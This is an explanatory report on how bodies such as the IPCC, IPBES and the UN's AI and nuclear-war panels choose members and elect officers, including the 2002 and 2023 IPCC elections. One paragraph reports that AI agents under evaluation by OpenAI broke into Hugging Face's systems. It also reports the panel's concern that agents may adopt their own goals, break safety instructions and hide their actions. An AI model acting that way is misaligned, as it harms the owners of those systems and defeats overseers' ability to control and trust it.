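Academies have only a supporting role in the IPCC and IPBES. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of about 150 academies, is an IPCC observer organisation. Its guide for applicants (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025) recommends applying through the national focal point and says the network may be able to help scientists who can find no other route. Academies cannot nominate candidates for the IPBES expert panel, so the network's *Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary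 Expert Panel* (2025) asks them to publicise the call for nominations and send candidates to their governments.

National academies had a much larger role in 2010, after critics found errors in an IPCC report. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which later became part of the InterAcademy Partnership, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council chose a committee of twelve from names suggested by national academies, and governments had no formal say. The chair was Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, and the vice-chair was Roseanne Diab of the Academy of Science of South Africa. About half the members came from developing countries, and most were not climate scientists, which suited a review of management and procedure.

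The academies worked quickly in 2010. The request came in March, the committee first met in May and the report appeared at the end of August. But the committee had twelve people reviewing an organisation's rules, which is a much smaller job than hundreds of authors assessing a whole field, so a standing panel may not be as fast.

The US National Academies, which advise the American government, have a more detailed published procedure:

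1. Staff collect suggestions from academy members, outside experts, the study's sponsors and others.
2. They put together a provisional committee that covers the necessary expertise and a balance of perspectives.
3. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves the provisional appointments.
4. The academies publish the names with short biographies, and the public normally has 20 days to comment.
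5. The committee discusses its members' possible conflicts and biases at its first meeting, and the academies can still change its membership.

Members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. American law also bars federal agencies from managing or controlling the committee, even when they pay for the study. The public comment period, which the IPCC lacks, lets outsiders point out a gap or a conflict before the work is far advanced, but the academies keep the final decision.

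### How independent are the academies?

Academies differ a great deal in who chooses their members and leaders. In Britain, the fellows of the Royal Society elect new fellows and the society's council. The society gets much of its income from government grants, but ministers do not choose its leaders.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution that reports directly to China's cabinet, which appoints the academy's president. In 2010, one of the InterAcademy Council's two co-chairs was Lu Yongxiang, president of the Chinese academy and a vice-chairman of the standing committee of China's parliament. A senior state official was therefore helping to lead a body that was supposedly independent of governments, though there is no sign that he slanted the review.

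An academy can also lose its independence quickly. In 2011 the Turkish government decreed that members of the Turkish Academy of Sciences could elect only a third of new members, and that state bodies would choose the rest. Dozens of members resigned, and some founded a rival Science Academy. In March 2017 the candidates for president of the Russian Academy of Sciences withdrew just before the election. Russia's parliament then changed the law so that the government must approve candidates before members vote.

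The US National Academies show both the strength and the weakness of a self-governing academy. In August 2025, while the Environmental Protection Agency was moving to withdraw its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the Academies began their own review of the evidence. They paid for it themselves and published it within about six weeks. They concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. But federal contracts pay for most of their work, and cancelled contracts had already forced them to cut staff that year.

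If a panel took one expert from each national academy, some countries' members would be chosen by independent scientists, while others' would be something close to state delegates. A central selection committee could reduce this problem by choosing among several nominees from each academy, but it could not choose anyone an academy had not nominated.

Many countries have no strong academy. Only a little more than half of Africa's 54 countries have an academy in the continent's network, and some of those academies have few staff and little money. The small island states of the Pacific had no regional academy until 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership has a committee that helps build academies' capacity to give advice, but that takes years. Academies also tend to elect people late in their careers, and in 2020 only about one in six members of the world's senior academies were women. Selectors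 can look beyond an academy's members, as the US National Academies regularly do, but its officers are likely to think first of people they know.

### The four models compared

The table describes how each model usually works. The open-call row covers panels where experts apply directly and the UN Secretary-General proposes or appoints the members.

| Model | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto | Speed | Whom it tends to leave out |
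|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State delegation (UNSCEAR) | Each member government | The same government; the General Assembly decides which states belong | Each government, but only over its own scientists | Quick to replace a delegate; about four years to admit a state, from lists drawn up every ten years | Scientists from non-member states; critics of their own government's policy |
| Academy (the 2010 IPCC review) | National academies | The international academy body | Academy leaders, and the government where it controls the academy | About two months from request to first meeting in 2010 | Women, younger researchers and countries without a strong academy |
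| Government-nominated (IPCC, IPBES) | Governments, and to a lesser extent organisations | A committee of elected scientists | A focal point can drop its own applicants; an IPBES nominator can refuse to confirm one | About four months for the IPCC's Working Group III in 2025 | Scientists whose governments nominate nobody and who lack contacts in an observer organisation |
| Open call (some newer UN panels) | The experts themselves | The Secretary-General, sometimes with a General Assembly vote | The Secretary-General, and a majority of governments where there is a vote | Usually months | People who do not hear of the call or lack an international reputation |

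## What if the UN Secretary-General appoints members after an open call?

Under an open call, scientists nominate themselves. The clearest test of this model so far is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members took office in February 2026.

The idea came from a group of technologists and academics that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Governments accepted it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and then spent most of a year negotiating the details.

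### What governments agreed in 2025

The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The mandate excludes military AI.

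The resolution has several rules on membership:

- Members serve for three years in their personal capacity.
- No more than two may have the same nationality, and no more than two the same affiliation.
- Employees of the UN system cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
- The Secretary-General must weigh expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States".

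The June draft (United Nations, 2025) contained both the limit on nationality and the clause on government nominations. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) dropped both and limited only shared affiliations, but the final text restored them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute behind these changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that his bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and a limited way to give the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. The final clause lets governments nominate candidates but only requires the Secretary-General to consider them.

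Governments agreed much less about how the panel should work. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the AI panel has no plenary to write its rules of procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not settle on a full set of principles and passed a vague resolution instead, so the 40 experts had to write their own rules while writing their first report.

### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The open call for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required people to apply in English by filling in an online form and emailing a CV of up to three pages. The post was unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. About 1.5 per cent of them got a place, compared with 18 per cent of nominees for the IPCC's current assessment.

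Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The review was independent of national governments but had little independence from the UN. Neither his statement nor the FAQ includes the reviewers' rankings, a shortlist or the number of appointees nominated by governments.

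On 4 February 2026, Guterres announced his list of 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. IISD, a Canada-based research institute, notes that only China, Germany and the United States had two members each. Because of the limit on nationality, American and Chinese citizens hold only four of the 40 seats, although companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models.

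The limit applies to citizenship, however, and many AI researchers work for foreign companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) gives the examples of Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, and Joëlle Barral, a French research director at Google DeepMind. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The limit on affiliation did not prevent this because it applies to each employer, not to the whole industry.

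### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly considered the list on 12 February, eight days after Guterres announced it. The United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

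The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to an Associated Press report carried by the Inquirer, the United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and it was concerned about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about transparency has some basis, since the UN published its criteria but not its reasons for choosing the members. But a more open selection would probably not have won the American vote, because the United States mainly objected to having a UN panel on AI at all.

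Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate alleged that this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and said these links raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other 39, and it abstained.

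Supporters mostly defended the panel's purpose. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and called for those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary governance alone. The British delegate said governments would have to trust the panel's independence and rigour, and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreement. Mexico praised the "reflection and diligence" of the selection, but in the UN's account of the debate nobody explained how the reviewers had cut 2,600 names to 40.

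### What the panel has produced

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel had four months to prepare a report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva in July.

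The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and any member could read another group's drafts or join its meetings. They met in person for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 meetings online. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that each member read the finished text and decided whether to sign off on it (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members who refused could have their disagreement recorded at the end of the report but could not stop publication, though nobody refused.

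Ressa told the delegates that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She also admitted that getting 40 people to agree makes a text more moderate, so governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also found that only a handful of organisations had trained the most advanced models, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

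On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with a thematic brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

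An IPCC working group could not get a full report through review so soon after an event. The brief concerned an American company, and no government had to approve it. But to publish this quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### How governments and critics responded

The governments that spoke at the June briefing were friendly but did not agree on what the panel was for. The United States did not speak. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" ones. India and Switzerland wanted the experts to stay out of policy. Bengio replied that the experts would not make recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Russia asked for a politically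 neutral text that did not cover military uses. The European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest when so many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

Outside critics were harsher. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report does not explain how the members chose their topics or settled disputes. They also ask why it gives much more room to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, but say they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt anyone's integrity. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

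Part of the complaint is that the report presents a "smoothed" consensus. The sign-off procedure let members dissent, but only at the end, when a dissenter would have had to stand apart from 39 colleagues. Ressa said members could challenge wording throughout the drafting and that dissent stayed visible. Dissent may have been visible to the members, but readers of the report cannot tell which findings were contested.

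Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". In his view, this leaves out the people who design and train them, and so obscures who is accountable. He concedes that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, which makes the definition look more like careless drafting than a settled view of the panel's 40 members.

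In September, the journalist Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The open call had required candidates to disclose such interests, but the preliminary report did not include members' individual declarations, so readers could not use them to check the allegation.

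### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The Secretary-General has more power over a smaller panel, on the effects of nuclear war, because he appoints its members without a General Assembly vote. The Assembly passed the resolution that created the panel in December 2024. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution as part of a coalition of 48 countries, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025).

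The nuclear powers were divided over the panel. Russia, Britain and France opposed it, but China was among 144 countries in favour, as were eight members of NATO, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. The United States neither supported nor opposed the resolution. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, interprets the opposition as a sign that some governments know how devastating their weapons are and want to hide this from the public. That is a guess about motives, since a government might also consider a new study unnecessary.

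The mandate of the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war covers the physical effects and social consequences of such a war, locally, regionally and worldwide, from the first days to decades later. The UN published a call for candidates in February 2025 and also invited governments to nominate people. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 21 scientists, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. Their fields range from radiation and climate to farming, medicine and economics, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

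Some members have strong connections to the subject. Manvendra Dubey is an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, as New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports. Masao Tomonaga, one of the deputy chairs, is a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bomb. At the first meeting, in September 2025, he told reporters that the panel hoped to show through science that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Few people have a better claim to be heard on the subject, but the panel ought to examine whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, and a sceptical government could quote his remark as proof that a leading member had already decided the answer.

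The chair, Ana María Cetto Kramis, reported good progress to a General Assembly committee in October 2025, according to TWAS, an academy for scientists in developing countries. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes an event in New York in April 2026 at which the panel consulted governments, scientists and other groups. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027, so it is too early to judge its work or the response of the governments that opposed it.

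### A report led by one chair

The International AI Safety Report follows a different model, in which a chair leads a team of independent writers. It grew out of a 2023 summit at which the British government asked Bengio to lead a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what the report says without needing any government's approval. The writers also don't have to be approved by a vote in an assembly.

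The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has writers from the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and Berkeley, and from think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI. Two advisers helped the chair plan it, one of them from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the secretariat.

Under this arrangement, government nominees do not write the safety report, but much depends on one person, whom one government chose. The safety report is also less separate from the UN panel than it looks, because Bengio leads both. In June the British delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the safety report. Ressa answered that the safety report had been an important source and that the panel's own report would cite it. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat them as independent confirmations.

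### What the Secretary-General still controls

The open call gives the UN AI panel considerable independence from national governments. No ministry can stop a scientist from applying, and none can edit the findings. The members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But much of the power governments gave up went to the Secretary-General.

The Secretary-General has the most influence over who gets in. With about 65 applicants for each place, his staff could have assembled many different panels that met every published criterion, including some more worried about catastrophic risk and some less. The General Assembly then had eight days to examine the proposed panel and voted on it as a whole. The IPCC's selection of authors is not very transparent either, but elected scientists choose them.

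The Secretary-General's staff also run the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the role to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the resolution instead called for help from across the UN system. That office still coordinates the secretariat, with some staff from other UN bodies. Its head, Amandeep Gill, presented the list of candidates alongside Guterres, so the office that helped to choose the experts now organises their work. However, according to the panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

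Reappointment could become another source of influence over members. Their terms end in February 2029, and the resolution contains no rule on whether they can serve again. If they can, anyone who wants a second term has a reason not to displease the official who draws up the list. That official will not be Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. These countries can therefore influence who draws up the list, although they cannot remove a scientist from it.

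### When a major power rejects the list

The American vote against the AI panel did not stop it because, unlike in the IPCC's plenary, a single government cannot block a decision in the General Assembly. Two Americans, Martha Palmer and Vipin Kumar, took their seats on the panel. Seven months later it published its brief on OpenAI's agents.

Rejection may still hurt the panel by making information harder to get. The panel has no power to demand information, and many of the companies it most needs to understand are American. Tucker and colleagues already criticise it for relying heavily on evidence that AI developers produce, and a hostile government in Washington will not help it get better evidence. The nuclear war panel has a similar difficulty. Its scientists can model smoke and fallout from public estimates of the world's arsenals, but Russia, Britain and France have little reason to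 share their war plans with a body they voted against.

The AI panel also depends on governments to survive. It relies on voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Because 117 countries voted for the panel, it would probably survive a second American objection as long as other governments keep paying.

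UN Geneva's *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* reports that when Guterres and Gill presented the candidates, Gill played down the risk of political division by recalling that scientists from across the world had worked together even during the Cold War. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, only partly supports his point, because both superpowers had their own delegations on it. The AI panel has American members, but the American government has no stake in what they write.

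## How are chairs and bureaus elected, and what do the elections decide?

The members of the UN's AI panel elect their own co-chairs. In the IPCC, governments elect the officers, who then choose the authors. A government that cannot put a scientist on a chapter team directly can still vote, about every seven years, for the officers who make that choice.

### What the officers can do

Author selection is probably the bureau's greatest power. Each working group's co-chairs lead the selection of its authors and then run the group until its report is finished, so they are likely to affect a single report more than the IPCC's chair does. The chair sets thematic priorities, represents the panel and manages the Synthesis Report, according to the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *New leadership for the IPCC*.

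Officers also preside when governments argue over a text. A chair cannot overrule a delegation, but a quick and well-informed one can suggest wording that gives it less to object to. Treber's *Neuer IPCC-Vorsitzender gewählt*, an account of the 2002 election written for the campaign group Germanwatch, reports that Robert Watson, as chair, almost always had alternative wording ready when delegates who defended oil interests, such as Saudi Arabia's, attacked a passage in a summary. This largely kept the text from being weakened further.

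Officers have less power over the timetable, because they can only propose one. In April 2002 the working groups' co-chairs told governments that a good assessment would take at least five years, and the plenary set 2007 as the finishing date. In the current cycle governments have not yet agreed to any schedule.

### The IPCC's election rules

Under the IPCC (2022) election procedures, only governments can nominate candidates. They should do so in writing at least a month ahead, but a delegation can also propose someone during the session. Every candidate must submit a CV and a conflict-of-interest form.

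Each delegation present casts one secret vote, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. If nobody reaches that in the first ballot, the top two go into a run-off. If two candidates tie twice, the presiding officer draws lots.

Delegates elect the IPCC's chair first, then its three vice-chairs, then the co-chairs of the working groups and of a task force on national emissions inventories, and finally the working groups' vice-chairs. The IPCC divides the 33 posts below the chair among the World Meteorological Organization's six regions, and the chair does not count towards any region's share.

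| Region | Member countries | Maximum seats | Countries per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |

Once a region has its full number of seats, its remaining candidates drop off the ballot. The three vice-chairs must also come from different regions, with at least one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each working group has two co-chairs. One must come from a developing country and the other normally comes from a developed one, and at least one of them must come from a country ready to host the group's support unit. Every region must also have a member in each working group's bureau and on the executive committee.

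The chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs normally serve one term and need the plenary's permission to stand again for the same office. The procedures explain how to replace an officer who resigns or cannot continue, but they give no government the right to recall one. Katherine Calvin could therefore remain a co-chair of Working Group III after NASA dismissed her.

### Nairobi, 2023

Four people stood for chair in July 2023. Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, had co-chaired Working Group III. Thelma Krug of Brazil and Debra Roberts of South Africa were the first women to stand for the post, and Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium was standing for the second time. The table gives the main results from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023).

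| Office | First ballot | Run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Skea (UK) 64, Krug (Brazil) 50, van Ypersele (Belgium) 24, Roberts (South Africa) 19 | Skea 90, Krug 69 |
| Vice-chair, developing country | Chang'a (Tanzania) 77, Roberts 28, Pichs-Madruga (Cuba) 27, Semenov (Russia) 18, Dlamini (Eswatini) 6 | Chang'a 111, Roberts 42 |
| Vice-chair, developed country | Ürge-Vorsatz (Hungary) 67, Pörtner (Germany) 61, Howden (Australia) 25 | Ürge-Vorsatz 94, Pörtner 59 |
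| Third vice-chair | Pichs-Madruga 91, Howden 60 | – |
| Working Group I co-chair, developing country | Zhang (China) 91, Browne Klutse (Ghana) 64 | – |
| Working Group I co-chair, developed country | Vautard (France) 94, Thorne (Ireland) 58 | – |
| Working Group II co-chair, developing country | Chow (Singapore) 65, Denton (The Gambia) 36, Ley (Mexico) 18, Thomas (Bahamas) 17, Safari (Iran) 16 | Chow 93, Denton 58 |
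| Working Group III co-chair, developing country | Pereira (Malaysia) 57, Garg (India) 51, Calvo (Peru) 37, Dhakal (Nepal) 6 | Pereira 89, Garg 61 |

The developed-country co-chairs of Working Groups II and III, Bart van den Hurk of the Netherlands and Calvin of the United States, had no opponents.

Roberts had the support of the African Union and of South Africa's president, according to Daily Maverick's *UK professor Jim Skea elected chair of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023). She received 19 votes, although Africa has 54 members. Unless very few African governments voted, many must have preferred someone else. Earth Negotiations Bulletin points out that a secret ballot lets delegates break promises to their region or to a candidate. South Africa then nominated her from the floor for vice-chair, and she came second to Ladislaus Chang'a. Regional rules kept her from competing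 for the third vice-chair's post because Africa already had a vice-chair.

The election of working group vice-chairs caused the most trouble. South America wanted two seats in Working Group II and would leave its seat in Working Group III empty in exchange, while Europe wanted two seats in each working group. The IPCC's secretary proposed adding a ninth vice-chair to Working Group II. The United States objected, and delegates eventually accepted an Argentine plan to fill the last three seats in separate ballots open to different regions. Mark Howden of Australia won the final seat after losing four earlier ballots for various posts that week.

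### Watson and Pachauri, 2002

Watson, an atmospheric chemist and chief scientist of the World Bank, had led the IPCC for five years when he sought a second term in 2002. He was the first incumbent to face rival candidates. The documents only partly support the widely remembered story that an oil company removed him as chair.

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent a memo to the White House's environmental council. He asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" He also asked whether three officials left over from the Clinton administration had lost their influence, according to the summary in Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*. He suggested that two scientists who doubted mainstream climate findings help manage American participation.

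India nominated Rajendra Pachauri, an engineer and economist who was already an IPCC vice-chair, in September 2001. Giles (2002) reported that his was the only nomination to arrive by the deadline of 15 March 2002. On 2 April the American government endorsed him in a State Department statement, *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (2002), which did not mention Watson. The statement noted that Pachauri would be the first chair from a developing country and nominated Susan Solomon, a leading researcher on the ozone hole, as co-chair of Working Group I. The Mail & Guardian quoted an unnamed American official as saying that "the administration is unhappy with Watson".

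These documents show that ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal and that the administration later withdrew its support for him, but not that the request caused the withdrawal. Revkin (2002) wrote in *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* that energy lobbyists had pressed for the change for a year, and that some were due to meet senior State Department officials on the day of the endorsement. White House officials told him that Randol's letter had no bearing on the decision. Lobbying on that scale may well have contributed to the decision, but Bush had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut emissions, and had reasons of his own to want a less outspoken chair.

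IPCC delegates suggested to Physics Today that the Bush administration had other motives for backing Pachauri (*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002)). His election would improve relations with India and let the administration claim to support developing countries. Most important, in their view, an IPCC without an American chair would carry less weight in American politics. The administration never confirmed these interpretations. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, alleged that industry lobbyists had worked with oil-exporting countries during the meeting in Geneva (NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002)). The group was campaigning for Watson, so its allegation needs support from other sources.

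Developing countries had reasons to support Pachauri that were unrelated to ExxonMobil. Europeans and Americans had held the chair since 1988. Pachauri also argued that there was too little research on how climate change would affect poorer countries, and he offered expertise in technology, economics and the social sciences. Ralph Cicerone, who had led a review of the IPCC's findings for the US National Academy of Sciences, saw this background as a weakness. He urged the State Department to choose another atmospheric scientist if it would not keep Watson, arguing that otherwise the IPCC would put much less emphasis on science.

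Most industrialised countries wanted Watson as chair, and they nominated him after the United States would not. Britain tried to arrange for Watson and Pachauri to share the post. Sir John Houghton, a former co-chair of Working Group I, told Physics Today that the idea was "understandably not attractive" to India, other developing countries or Pachauri.

The election took most of three days, largely because nobody was sure of the rules. Treber recounts an argument over whether the vote had already begun. Portugal, Germany and Britain wanted a break to consult their region, but Saudi Arabia did not. Delegates threatened to remove the presiding officer, and the meeting then broke for lunch. That afternoon Pachauri won 76 votes, Watson 49 and José Goldemberg of Brazil 7, with one ballot invalid, according to the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003).

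Pachauri needed 67 votes. The United States had one, so it could have decided the election only by bringing at least nine other governments with it. Japan also supported Pachauri, and Treber heard a rumour that most of Africa did. But the ballot was secret and the tellers destroyed the slips, so nobody can count how many governments followed the United States and how many just wanted a chair from a developing country. Developing countries had enough votes to elect one without American help. Pachauri rejected the idea that oil companies could sway the IPCC directly. He conceded only that they might put pressure on some governments (Mantell, 2002), which is roughly what Watson's supporters accused them of doing.

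The confusion in Geneva led the plenary to order written election procedures, which it adopted in 2006. Under the current version, governments should not nominate a citizen of another country without the consent of that country's government. Other countries would therefore find it harder today to nominate a candidate whose own government had withdrawn its support.

The next contested election for chair was in Dubrovnik in 2015. Six candidates stood, and Hoesung Lee, a South Korean energy economist, beat van Ypersele in a run-off by 78 votes to 56, according to the IPCC (2015).

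### How IPBES chooses its leaders

In IPBES, two bodies share the work that the IPCC gives to its bureau. One is IPBES's own bureau, which has ten officers, two from each of the five UN regions. The chair and four vice-chairs come from different regions and must have relevant scientific expertise, while the other five oversee administration, including the budget and the secretariat's performance. According to IPBES's *Guidance document on the nomination and selection process* (2012), governments propose candidates, each region agrees on its two, and the plenary elects them by consensus unless it decides to vote.

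The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, in which each region has five seats, holds most of the scientific power. It chooses authors, guides the planning of assessments and reviews drafts several times. Governments propose its members too, and the regions again choose among the nominees. If a region cannot agree, the plenary decides. Members serve for three years and can win one further term.

The panel's latest election was due at IPBES's twelfth plenary, in early 2026. According to IPBES's *Note on the nomination and selection process* (2025), 15 of the 25 members had completed two terms and could not stand again. Africa and the Asia-Pacific region each had only one member who could return. Such high turnover prevents a small group from controlling author selection for decades, but it also requires many newcomers to learn the procedures at once.

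Under the rules, the panel's members serve as individuals chosen for their expertise and do not represent their region. But some are government employees. The outgoing panel included an official from Pakistan's climate ministry and another from Malaysia's wildlife department.

IPBES publishes every candidate's CV and the name of the government that proposed them. When a region settles its list in private and the plenary accepts it by consensus, delegates avoid an exhausting week like the one in Nairobi, but outsiders have no vote counts from which to learn whom the governments passed over or how close the contest was.

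### Did different winners produce different reports?

The 2002 election is the best case to examine because the two main candidates differed in background and style. Pachauri said he worked by "extensive delegation", whereas Watson was known for a hands-on approach. Physics Today expected the election to bring more attention to particular regions and to the social effects of climate change.

Replacing Watson with Pachauri as chair did not produce the milder conclusions that some in the oil industry may have hoped for. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a probability above 66 per cent, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely", or above 90 per cent, and called the warming itself "unequivocal". Solomon, the Bush administration's nominee, co-chaired the working group that reached the 2007 conclusions.

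However, the 2007 report drew on six more years of research than the 2001 report, and nobody can know how it would have differed with Watson as chair. Governments had also settled some important matters themselves at the plenary session that elected Pachauri. They decided that the next assessment would be shorter, emphasise recent information and appear in 2007.

Later chairs have also had limited control over the agenda. Darby reported that Lee campaigned for closer links with business and finance. But governments at the Paris climate summit requested the best-known report of his term, on 1.5°C of warming. Skea won partly because delegates admired his punctuality after long delays to the previous Synthesis Report, but three years later governments still had not agreed on his timetable.

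A chair's influence is therefore easier to see in how the IPCC runs than in what it concludes. Co-chairs may affect the conclusions more, since a different pair could choose different authors. That is hard to test because the losing candidates never draw up a list of authors.

### Science, diplomacy or national weight?

In its letter inviting nominations in 2023, the IPCC suggested that a government "may wish to be represented in the next IPCC Bureau" (IPCC (2023)). The wording is odd for an election of scientists, but many governments probably do see the election as a way to be represented.

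Candidates from powerful countries do not always win. Malaysia's candidate beat India's for co-chair of Working Group III, and Tanzania's beat South Africa's for vice-chair. Russia's candidate, Sergey Semenov, lost four ballots, and Russia won no seat. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that alliances and rivalries unrelated to the candidates sometimes affect the voting, and the war in Ukraine may have hurt Semenov. But Svitlana Krakovska of Ukraine lost contests for three seats at the same session, so sympathy for one side cannot explain both results. Wealth matters more for the developed-country co-chairs, because a government that can offer to host a support unit has an advantage.

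Scientific standing helps people get nominated more reliably than it helps them win. All four candidates for chair in 2023 had long experience of the IPCC. Skea seems to have stood out for his diplomacy, since he had recently steered governments through the approval of a difficult report on mitigation. Roberts and Hans-Otto Pörtner had led Working Group II through the previous assessment, but neither was elected to a post in Nairobi. Nor was Krug, whom 69 governments had backed for chair.

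The regional limits exclude some strong candidates and can put people in working groups outside their main field. North and Central America and the Caribbean needed a vice-chair in Working Group I, which covers physical science. Canada nominated Sherilee Harper from the floor, and she won unopposed, although her main field is climate and health, a subject for Working Group II. But without the limits, the countries with the most climate scientists could fill most of the bureau, and many governments would have less reason to trust its choice of authors.

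The balance between men and women has no comparable protection. Under the rules, governments are only asked to consider it. Women made up 38 per cent of the candidates nominated in advance in 2023 and won three of the twelve most senior posts, one fewer than in 2015.

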